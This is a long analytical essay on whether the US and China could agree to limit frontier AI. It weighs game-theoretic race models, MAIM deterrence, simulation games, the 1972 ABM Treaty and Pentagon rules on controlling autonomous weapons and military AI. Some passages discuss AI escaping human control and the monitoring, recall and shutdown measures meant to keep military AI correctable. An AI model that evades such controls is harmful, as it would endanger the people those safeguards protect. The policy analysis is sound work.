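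In their model, unlike the simple game, a government may pause even when its rival races, which makes sense if a second racer adds to the danger. If one racer brought a 20% risk of catastrophe and two brought 60%, a country in the simple game would lose 80 points by pausing alone and 110 by joining the race.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the conditions for a pause, but they rely mostly on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how officials weigh the risk. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

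### What each side can see

Governments can also monitor each other and respond. In the worked game at p = 20%, a country expects 40 if it cheats on an agreement unnoticed and 10 if it keeps the agreement. If its rival notices at once and joins in, the country ends up in an even race and expects −20. Cheating is worthwhile only if the rival has less than a 50% chance of noticing in time. With perfect monitoring and an immediate response, restraint becomes stable once p reaches 6.7%, rather than 30%.

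*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race, and if it is high, the only stable outcome is for the firms to hold their models back until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels either outcome is stable, so which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

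Suppose that the profits of two firms racing level with each other would grow by 20% a year, and that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Pacing, which means slowing to the speed of safety research, then gives up 10 points of growth. Both firms therefore do better by pacing if racing brings a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, but in this model it never rules out a race. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its internal models can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

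*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If each finds out slowly enough, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. Disaster is also certain, even between two sensible firms, when each thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make matters worse at first, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

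Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, and Fudenberg and Koh found that it usually helped, but they meant different kinds of information. A government has a reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is close behind, and a reason to stop if it learns that its rival has stopped. Inspectors in a data centre would probably find out both.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is about companies, though they think its results might apply to the United States and China. The companies in the model care only about lost profits, so a government that also cared about the people a disaster would kill should be more willing to slow down.

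### Keep the lead, threaten sabotage or agree to stop

Some Americans who believe AI could give a country a decisive advantage conclude that theirs must win it. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else. They also quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, urged democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

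Opponents of unilateral restraint mainly argue that a Chinese victory would spread authoritarian rule. They also doubt that China would stop. As Roussel and colleagues report, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral ban on superintelligence would give China an enormous advantage. It cited the head of Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Some add that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But an American lead of three to six months may be too short for that.

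Amodei is now more supportive of slowing down. At Davos in January 2026 he said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In September he publicly called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the decisive advantage just as seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they expect rivals to stop anyone from winning it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later defence of that paper, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, perhaps by hacking its training runs or attacking its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes turning such threats into a stable form of deterrence called Mutual Assured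 AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If it worked, a country would lose nothing by restraint, since it could not win by racing.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that MAIM has no stable equilibrium and makes miscalculation more likely. The worked game shows how this could happen. At p = 10%, a country that races alone expects 70. Suppose its rival can stop 80% of such attempts, and that a failed attempt leaves both countries with the 10 they had before. The racer still expects 22, which is more than 10, so it will try. To deter it, the sabotage must do at least 15 points of extra damage. A country that suffers that much damage might well retaliate. The rival might also attack by mistake, taking an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,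 Mazarr's essay for the research organisation RAND, proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions used to justify a race and argue that those assumptions make it irrational. If superintelligence would make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or thought it might win the race. An AI powerful enough to defeat every army would also be a catastrophe if it escaped control, and the rapid progress that makes it decisive would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the project succeeded, the few Americans who controlled the AI could dominate the United States as well as China.

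Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself. In the worked game, this is true only when p, the chance of losing control, is above 30%. Katzke and Futerman also count the risks of war and domestic tyranny, so their position does not require p to be that high. They accept that a government might still race if it sees a 10% chance of disaster from its own project but a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, because racing then looks safer.

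The amount of trust this dilemma requires is less clear. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, read as their text requires, are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the side that held back. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. In the worked game at p = 40%, it needs to be 60% sure. If Katzke and Futerman's numbers are closer to the truth, even poor verification would be enough.

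Katzke and Futerman are also more hopeful about verification than Vaynman and Volpe, who put AI among the technologies that states almost never manage to limit. They agree about AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, and that inspecting it would reveal little about the rest of the economy. But commercial developers train their best general-purpose models in the same kind of data centre, so the project might look like an ordinary product until late in its development. Katzke and Futerman concede that developers might also learn to spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

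Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the Prisoner's Dilemma for another reason. They argue that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race, so nobody should weigh the benefits of racing as if the rival's choice were fixed. They also think advocates exaggerate the benefits of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that when there are many developers, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries and reported that several of the projects dismissed safety concerns. But few of those projects had computing power close to that of the leading American and Chinese firms.

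### If power comes from spreading AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters so much. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve many industries. He argues that countries rise by spreading these technologies through their economies, whether or not they invented them. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained many ordinary engineers and spread machine-based production across its industries, even though other countries led in much of the science.

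Katzke and Futerman apply Ding and Allan Dafoe's version of this argument to military power. If AI improves gradually, knowledge of it leaks across borders, and a country can stay competitive without having the best model. A country would then give up little by accepting a brief limit on the most advanced models. In the worked game, if winning were worth only 30 and losing 0, both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race once p exceeded 2.3%, and neither would want to race alone once p exceeded 8.7%.

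The two countries seem to be betting on different sources of power. A JPMorganChase report says the United States is betting on the most capable models, and China on adoption, scale and putting AI into physical systems. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says China has a sizable advantage in physical applications such as delivery drones and humanoid robots because it can manufacture cheaply at scale. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest depended only on computing power and the race to AGI. That condition matters because a pause on the largest models would not affect China's strengths in manufacturing and adoption.

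If Ding is right that spreading AI is what makes a country powerful, rules that slow its use in factories and offices, or stop Chinese firms from releasing their models openly, would weaken a country more than a pause at the frontier. The argument is weakest where a single model can have immediate effects. Bankers worried about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to their software long before it could have spread through the economy. Ding's history also offers little evidence about a technology that improves itself, which is the case that believers in a decisive advantage have in mind.

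### Who believes in a decisive lead

This belief is common among American officials and planners. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* quotes Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who says American planners expect the first country to reach AGI to "usher in the 100-year dynasty". Bessent's remark that losing in AI would mean "game over" fits this view.

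Chinese leaders probably hold this view less strongly. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, an article published shortly before the May 2026 summit, reported that Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of growth, more like nuclear power than a nuclear weapon. An article in The Wire China found that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was imminent, and that top leaders had not made it a national priority. High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) distinguishes Chinese technologists, who talk openly about AGI, from policymakers, who don't seem focused on a race to it.

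The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disagrees. It quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, months after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a model that many people considered close to the frontier. It also reads one of his earlier speeches as presupposing AGI ambitions, though he did not use the term. Xi's words show that he wants China to lead in AI, but not that he expects one breakthrough to settle the contest, and Chinese leaders talk about other industries in similar terms. Some Chinese entrepreneurs do see an arms race, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Economist, and they may eventually persuade the government.

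Chinese diplomats have floated a pause in AI development, but this reveals little about their fears, since a country that is behind has reason to want a pause anyway. A government can also reject a limit without believing that a lead in AI would be decisive. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a stronger partner. The memory of the unequal treaties of the nineteenth century makes officials wary of a deal that would keep China in second place.

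A race may start even if only one country places a high value on winning. Suppose the United States values winning at 100, while China values winning at only 30 but losing at −50. At p = 20%, China would not race against a restrained America. But America would race against a restrained China, and China, expecting this, would race as well. America ends up with −20 and China with −48, whereas each would have had 10 if both had held back. If this is roughly the situation, evidence that Chinese leaders are relaxed about AGI will prevent a race only if Americans believe it and also come to value winning less.

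### Playing out a race

In a simulation game, people make the choices that a formula assumes. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies, usually the United States, China and firms such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn, a team takes two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and a dice roll often settles whether the final AI system is safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

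In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader, much as Katzke and Futerman fear and Hendrycks expects. Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually cheated. In almost every game, the facilitators asked teams whether they wanted to delay releasing the final system for safety reasons, and none ever did. Games in which players paused before reaching AGI often ended better, which suggests that restraint is easier to agree on while the final system is still some way off.

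These results are weak evidence about governments. The three people who ran the games also designed the game and wrote the paper. They filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games, and they give few counts of how often anything happened. They built the game to teach people about AI risk, deliberately made AI progress fast, and set victory rules that encourage teams to compete. Most players already had an interest in AI, and more than half the games took place in Britain or the United States, with none recorded in China. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, but this may reflect the players' own views more than Beijing's.

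*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of disaster, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Attitudes to risk contributed to unsafe play, but so did early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. Because unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, the experiment does not show how people behave when a disaster would hit both sides.

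## A historical test: the 1972 ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is a real example of governments deciding whether to give up a weapon they wanted, a decision that games and laboratory experiments resemble only loosely. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The two superpowers gave up almost all defence against each other's nuclear missiles while American troops were still fighting a North Vietnamese army that Moscow supplied.

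### Why a shield leads to more missiles

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor built to destroy a nuclear warhead on its way to the target. The American interceptors of the 1960s carried their own nuclear warheads, designed to explode near the incoming one. By the end of that decade, each superpower could devastate the other even after a surprise attack. Many strategists thought this mutual vulnerability kept the peace, because neither side could gain by striking first.

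A missile shield upsets the arrangement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and that 300 would survive a surprise attack and could be fired back. If its rival builds 200 interceptors and each stops one warhead, only 100 get through. To get 300 through again, the country needs 500 surviving missiles, which at the same survival rate means a total of about 1,670. It could instead put three warheads on each missile it already has. The 300 surviving missiles would then carry 900 warheads, of which 700 would get through, and the rival would need 800 interceptors to cut that to 100.

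Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made this argument to members of Congress in June 1972, as William Burr recounts in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001), a collection of declassified American documents. A shield can also look like preparation for an attack, because a country that struck first would only have to stop the few missiles its victim had left. In a November 1969 statement that Burr included in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (2000), Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, said that even a thin shield might grow into one that made a first strike easier.

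### The terms

The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a field of long-range missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. The treaty banned nationwide ABM defences. It also banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

Each country used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A joint commission dealt with complaints. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" put its "supreme interests" at risk.

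The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose one in North Dakota, which Congress closed within a few years. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, after Russia refused to amend the treaty to allow new American defences, and the United States left in June 2002.

### From twelve sites to two

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow, and Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, came under pressure to build an American system. In January 1967 he proposed talks to Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin, who avoided the subject when they met that summer. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, notes that Moscow had rejected a freeze on nuclear arsenals in 1964 because it was behind, and that it wanted parity before negotiating. The Johnson administration then announced a light missile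 shield, justifying it as a defence against China. Moscow agreed to talks in 1968, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed them for more than a year.

Nixon wanted missile defenses, and in March 1969 his administration proposed Safeguard, a system of 12 sites meant to stop an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack and to protect some American missiles from a Soviet attack. Two months later Kissinger advised him that a ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest". Kissinger reasoned that a ban would make Soviet retaliation more destructive and so might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis.

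Congress was much less keen. Many members doubted that Safeguard would work and feared that it would speed up the arms race. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Congress paid for work at two sites and showed little interest in the other ten.

In April 1970, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Americans offered to let each side defend only its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. The Soviet delegation accepted almost at once. The Soviet Union could keep the defenses it had already built around Moscow and would no longer have to worry about the American Safeguard system.

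Within a year the White House was trying to get out of its own offer. In March 1971 it proposed that the United States have four sites and the Soviet Union one, and a Soviet delegate spent the meeting good-humouredly asking how anyone could think this fair. The Americans came down to three sites, then two. That August Kissinger privately admitted to a visitor that he had "no military rationale" for the sites protecting missiles. He wanted to keep them because the administration had asked Congress for the money and because they put pressure on Moscow. He also said he could not understand how the United States had come to accept the defence of capitals.

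Meanwhile Kissinger was negotiating in secret with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They agreed to pair an ABM agreement with a freeze on offensive weapons, and Nixon announced the plan on 20 May 1971. When a Soviet negotiator had raised a similar deal with the official American delegation earlier that month, Kissinger had accused Dobrynin of bad faith. He seems to have worried mainly that the White House would lose the credit.

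The delegations worked out the final terms themselves. In April 1972, on the flight back from a joint cross-country skiing trip in Lapland, the American diplomat Raymond Garthoff and two Soviet colleagues discussed allowing each country two sites, with about 100 interceptors per site. A few days later in Moscow, Brezhnev read the same terms to Kissinger, describing them as a response to an American proposal, and Kissinger accepted.

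### Four explanations

In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler credits the treaty to a community of American scientists and strategists. He argues that they developed the theory of arms control, persuaded the US government to negotiate on that basis, and passed the theory on to the Soviet Union. *Adler* (2008), a blog post of notes on the article, quotes him as saying that they also drafted rules, studied ways of checking compliance, and proposed conditions for withdrawal.

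Soviet statements changed in the way this explanation predicts. In early 1967 Soviet officials still rejected the idea that missile defences were dangerous. By the end of 1969 Semenov was arguing that they were, and in late 1971 his delegation proposed the ban on defending national territory. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, told Kissinger this was evidence that Moscow accepted the theory of mutual deterrence.

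But the Soviet Union had simpler reasons to want a limit. In 1970 the Central Intelligence Agency reported that the Soviets had scaled back their planned missile defences around Moscow, probably because they had realised that a determined attack could overwhelm or exhaust the interceptors. Their rival also had better electronics. A government in that position would want a limit whatever it thought about deterrence. The American leaders who signed the treaty were hardly persuaded by the experts. Weeks before the summit, Nixon told Kissinger that he couldn't care less about SALT. The experts probably had more influence on Congress and on Smith's delegation than on the president.

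In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer starts with the officials in Washington who wanted an advantage. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American firms could build far better missile defences than Soviet ones. By the autumn of 1969 they had concluded that Congress would not pay for them, so they backed a strict limit to hold the Soviet Union to the few sites that Congress would allow the United States. When the Senate seemed more willing to pay in 1970, they regretted the offer and pushed for the four-to-one ratio. Later they wanted thousands of short-range interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviet Union stayed at one site, which Nixon and Kissinger thought Moscow would never accept.

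Laird and Packard still got some of what they wanted. A complete ban would have been easier to check, because any test would have violated it, but they accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. The treaty also permitted research into new technologies, short of testing, and the Pentagon insisted on the withdrawal clause. Smith saw the treaty as a permanent limit on a dangerous weapon, while Laird and Packard saw it as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until American technology and politics were ready. Maurer regards the 2001 withdrawal as the natural outcome of their plan.

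This may give them too much credit for foresight. The North Dakota site, which was supposed to give the army practical experience, closed within a few years, and the treaty outlasted the Soviet Union, which it was meant to constrain. Other conservatives think arms control has generally worked against the United States. According to its foreword, *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) traces this pattern over a century.

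Maurer's account does solve a puzzle about relative gains. On Grieco's theory, the United States should have refused to limit a technology in which it expected to lead. But as Lieshout pointed out, a state compares an agreement with what will happen without one. If Congress would not pay for a large shield, the United States was going to have a small one anyway, and the treaty limited the Soviet Union to a small one too.

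*Eric Grynaviski's Constructive Illusions* (2014), a summary of his book, argues that the superpowers cooperated in the 1970s because they misunderstood each other. Its main example for the ABM Treaty is the agreement of 20 May 1971, which tied the ABM talks to the talks on offensive weapons. The English text said that the two sides would work out the offensive limits "together with" the ABM agreement. The Americans took this to mean at the same time, alternating between the two subjects every few weeks. The Russian text used the weaker word "pri", and the Soviet negotiator Semenov concluded that the ABM Treaty would come first. Each government could therefore announce the deal as a success, and walking away would then have been embarrassing for either.

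The misunderstanding helps explain why the talks started moving again in 1971 after months of deadlock, but it explains little about the treaty's contents. It affected the order of the talks, and both governments already wanted some limit on ABMs. When negotiating the text, they spent months on the definition of an ABM system and argued over single words, because neither side wanted to be surprised later. Grynaviski's stronger claim, that the superpowers would not have cooperated if they had understood each other, is hard to test because it is about something that did not happen. Kissinger's misjudgement of how Moscow would react to the 1970 offer may have done more for the treaty than the translation did.

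Domestic politics best explains why the United States scaled back its missile defences. The administration began with a plan for 12 sites and ended with one, which Congress soon closed. It made cuts at each stage because it could not get the money. Nixon also had personal motives. After the May announcement, Kissinger told him that it would "break the back of this generation of Democratic leaders", and in 1972 Nixon was running for re-election with the Vietnam War still unfinished.

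The explanations overlap. Scientists who accepted the theory of mutual deterrence gave Congress its arguments against Safeguard, and Congress's refusal to fund it then led Laird and Packard to support a limit. Soviet politics are much harder to judge because nearly all the documents come from American archives, but there are signs of disagreement in Moscow too. In January 1972 a Soviet diplomat hinted to Garthoff that other members of his delegation, presumably the military ones, would not give way on future weapons.

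### Missiles with several warheads

The interim agreement that Nixon and Brezhnev signed with the treaty froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Since August 1968 the United States had been testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to release several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Pentagon had justified them largely as a way to get through Soviet missile defenses.

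In June 1969 Smith proposed to "stop where we are" by banning both ABMs and MIRVs. He warned that a partial limit would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, but they could not show whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several. Checking would have required inspectors, whom the Soviet Union refused to admit. A ban therefore had to come before either country had tested MIRVs enough to rely on them.

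By that June the United States had carried out seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more within a year. Forty-five members of Congress warned that the "nuclear genie" would soon be out of the bottle. Kissinger advised Nixon that a pause in testing would limit his options, and the tests continued. The talks were limiting missile defences but not MIRVs. In July 1970 Packard argued that it would be easier to justify the MIRV programme to Congress if the Soviet Union kept its missile defences around Moscow.

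For a while the American gamble seemed to work. The interim agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 launchers for land-based missiles and 740 for missiles on submarines, while the United States was allowed 1,054 and 656. But in June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that the United States had about 5,900 warheads on its missiles and the Soviet Union about 3,700. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead even if the Soviet Union developed MIRVs too.

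The Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974, and according to Kieninger it then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Some American intelligence projections gave it 14,000 by the mid-1980s, which proved far too high. Even so, when the two countries were negotiating the START treaty in 1990, each declared more than 10,000 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers. (Haig had counted only missiles, so the figures are not directly comparable.)

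MIRVs also weakened the mutual vulnerability that the ABM Treaty was supposed to protect. An attacker with single-warhead missiles uses up at least one missile for each one it destroys, but a missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. When both sides have such missiles, each has more reason to fire first in a crisis.

Kieninger blames Nixon and Kissinger for missing what he considers a real chance to stop the race in 1969. He may be too confident that Moscow would have agreed to a ban while it was behind. Johnson had approved the MIRV programme in 1965, so the treaty did not create it. But Kissinger had promised that limiting missile defences would reduce the incentive to build offensive weapons, and warhead numbers kept rising for years. Without the treaty, both countries might have built even more. Burr cautiously concludes that the treaty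 prevented a race in missile defences and may have slowed the offensive race slightly.

### How far the parallel with AI goes

By 1972 there were good reasons to think that Safeguard would not work. Nixon's scientific advisers concluded in January 1970 that it would do little to save American missiles from a Soviet attack. That April, senior people at Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House that Safeguard's radars could not tell warheads from balloons and other decoys. In January 1971 Kissinger's own staff estimated that, in the worst case they considered for 1979, four sites would save only about ten more missiles than no defence. So the United States gave up an expensive system that would probably have failed. Limits on AI, by contrast, would mean giving up systems that already work and that companies expect to earn a lot of money from.

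Congress could also stop Safeguard by refusing to fund it. Private investors fund most American AI development, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop AI development, over the objections of some of the largest companies in the country. Missile defence had no customers apart from the government, and no comparable industry depended on it. Bell Laboratories, which worked on Safeguard, was uncomfortable with the public criticism it received for doing so.

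Checking compliance was relatively easy. Missile launchers and large radars take years to build, and satellites can count them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, and the treaty remained in force. Satellites can also detect data centres, but not the AI models trained in them.

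The radars did have other uses, such as warning of an attack and tracking objects in space, so the negotiators set technical limits. They restricted early-warning radars to the edges of each country, facing outwards, and capped the power of most other large radars at 3 million watt-metres squared. The Soviet side tried to raise the cap to 50 million and gave in just before the summit. A cap on the computing power used to train an AI model would be a similar rule, but it would probably go out of date faster, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power.

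One of the longest arguments in the talks was about future technology. The Americans wanted to cover weapons that did not yet exist, such as lasers. Aleksander Shchukin, a Soviet negotiator, objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". The two sides eventually agreed to discuss limits on any new kind of system "based on other physical principles" before deploying it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty so that it could test space-based defences, and the Clinton administration later reversed this. Most fears about AI concern models that nobody has built yet, so an AI treaty would depend far more on clauses like this one than the ABM Treaty did.

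AI risk may be easier to separate from rivalry in one respect. An ABM system was dangerous mainly because of how the rival would respond to it. A government had no reason to give one up unless the other side did the same or its own legislature would not fund it. A powerful AI system might also harm the country that built it, so a government has some reason to be careful whatever its rival does.

The Soviet Union's behaviour also suggests what China might accept. Moscow refused a freeze on missiles in 1964, when it was behind and catching up, but welcomed a low, equal limit on missile defences, where it expected to fall behind. By this logic, Beijing would reject a freeze that kept American models ahead and would be more interested in an equal ceiling low enough to cancel the American lead. Washington would be least willing to accept that kind of ceiling, unless it doubted that it could keep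 its lead.

### What one treaty can establish

The ABM Treaty refutes the strongest claim against separability, that rivals never limit a weapon they see as central to their security. Neither side had to trust the other or settle the wider rivalry first. Kissinger hoped to make arms control depend on Soviet help in Vietnam and the Middle East, but he got little. On his secret trip to Moscow in April 1972, he made hardly any progress on Vietnam but still secured the main terms of the treaty. So ABM limits were largely separable politically from the wider rivalry, although the invasion of Czechoslovakia shows that a crisis could delay them.

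The treaty also served competitive aims. Some officials who supported it hoped to overtake the Soviet Union under its protection, and both countries put their effort into weapons it did not limit. Similarly, if an AI agreement limited the size of training runs, developers might put more money into running models for longer or into military applications.

A single treaty cannot show how often rivals reach such agreements. The ABM Treaty is well known because it succeeded, unlike the superpowers' later talks on anti-satellite weapons. Safeguard was expensive, unreliable and easy to count from space, and it had no civilian use. AI shares few of these features, and because Safeguard had all of them at once, we can't tell which ones an agreement could do without.

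## Control measures that armed forces want for themselves

The superpowers limited their missile defences as part of a bargain. Armed forces accept some other limits without getting anything in return, because a weapon they cannot reliably control endangers their own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British jet and an American one for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Such accidents give commanders a reason to want better safeguards on new systems, whether or not a rival adopts them.

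Armed forces have the same self-interest in preventing other failures. A drone that loses contact with its operator should stop or come home, since an enemy may be jamming it or trying to take it over. A commander needs to be able to call off an attack if the target turns out to be a hospital or a ceasefire begins.

Suppose a recall switch costs an army 1 unit and cuts the chance of a serious malfunction in an operation from 5% to 1%, and a malfunction would cost the army 100 units. The army gains 3 units on average by fitting the switch, even if its rival does nothing. Under Grieco's formula, a government that cares about relative gains would want the switch even more, because the rival gains nothing from it.

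### What the American rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. Its latest update dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The updated version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

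Designers must build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapons use force. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the weapon needs protection against tampering. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and test again when the software changes. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

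None of this depends on what China or Russia does, so it is good evidence that an army will adopt controls for its own reasons. But the rules have gaps. A weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack does not need the senior review if an operator supervises it and it targets only objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

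The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not forbid any weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but thought the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Pentagon's interest in control is limited. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

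In June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires military and intelligence agencies to make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. It also promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary, so the administration evidently sees no conflict between controlling its AI and trying to win with it.

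Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had made this a realistic concern. Armed forces have an obvious reason to want such a rule, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon in the middle of a war. But the rule also removes a safeguard, because a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in its model could no longer shut it down on its own authority.

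Congress may add to these requirements. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, with fail-safes for taking manual control. The bill would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon and create a database of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

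### How closely the Pentagon follows its own principles

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards the Pentagon's six 2021 principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four of the 10 officials said their projects' requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps to teach the principles had filled three of the 10 posts it was allowed.

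Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, if commanders wanted reliable AI as much as the argument from self-interest implies, the Pentagon would presumably fill those jobs. The Arms Control Association reported that the administration also proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions. An army can want reliable weapons and still skimp on the testing that would make them reliable, because money and staff spent on testing can't go to buying weapons.

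The Pentagon has been stricter about software, where a hidden bug in its own systems would hurt it more than anyone else. Rules that took effect in September treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### What speed does to human control

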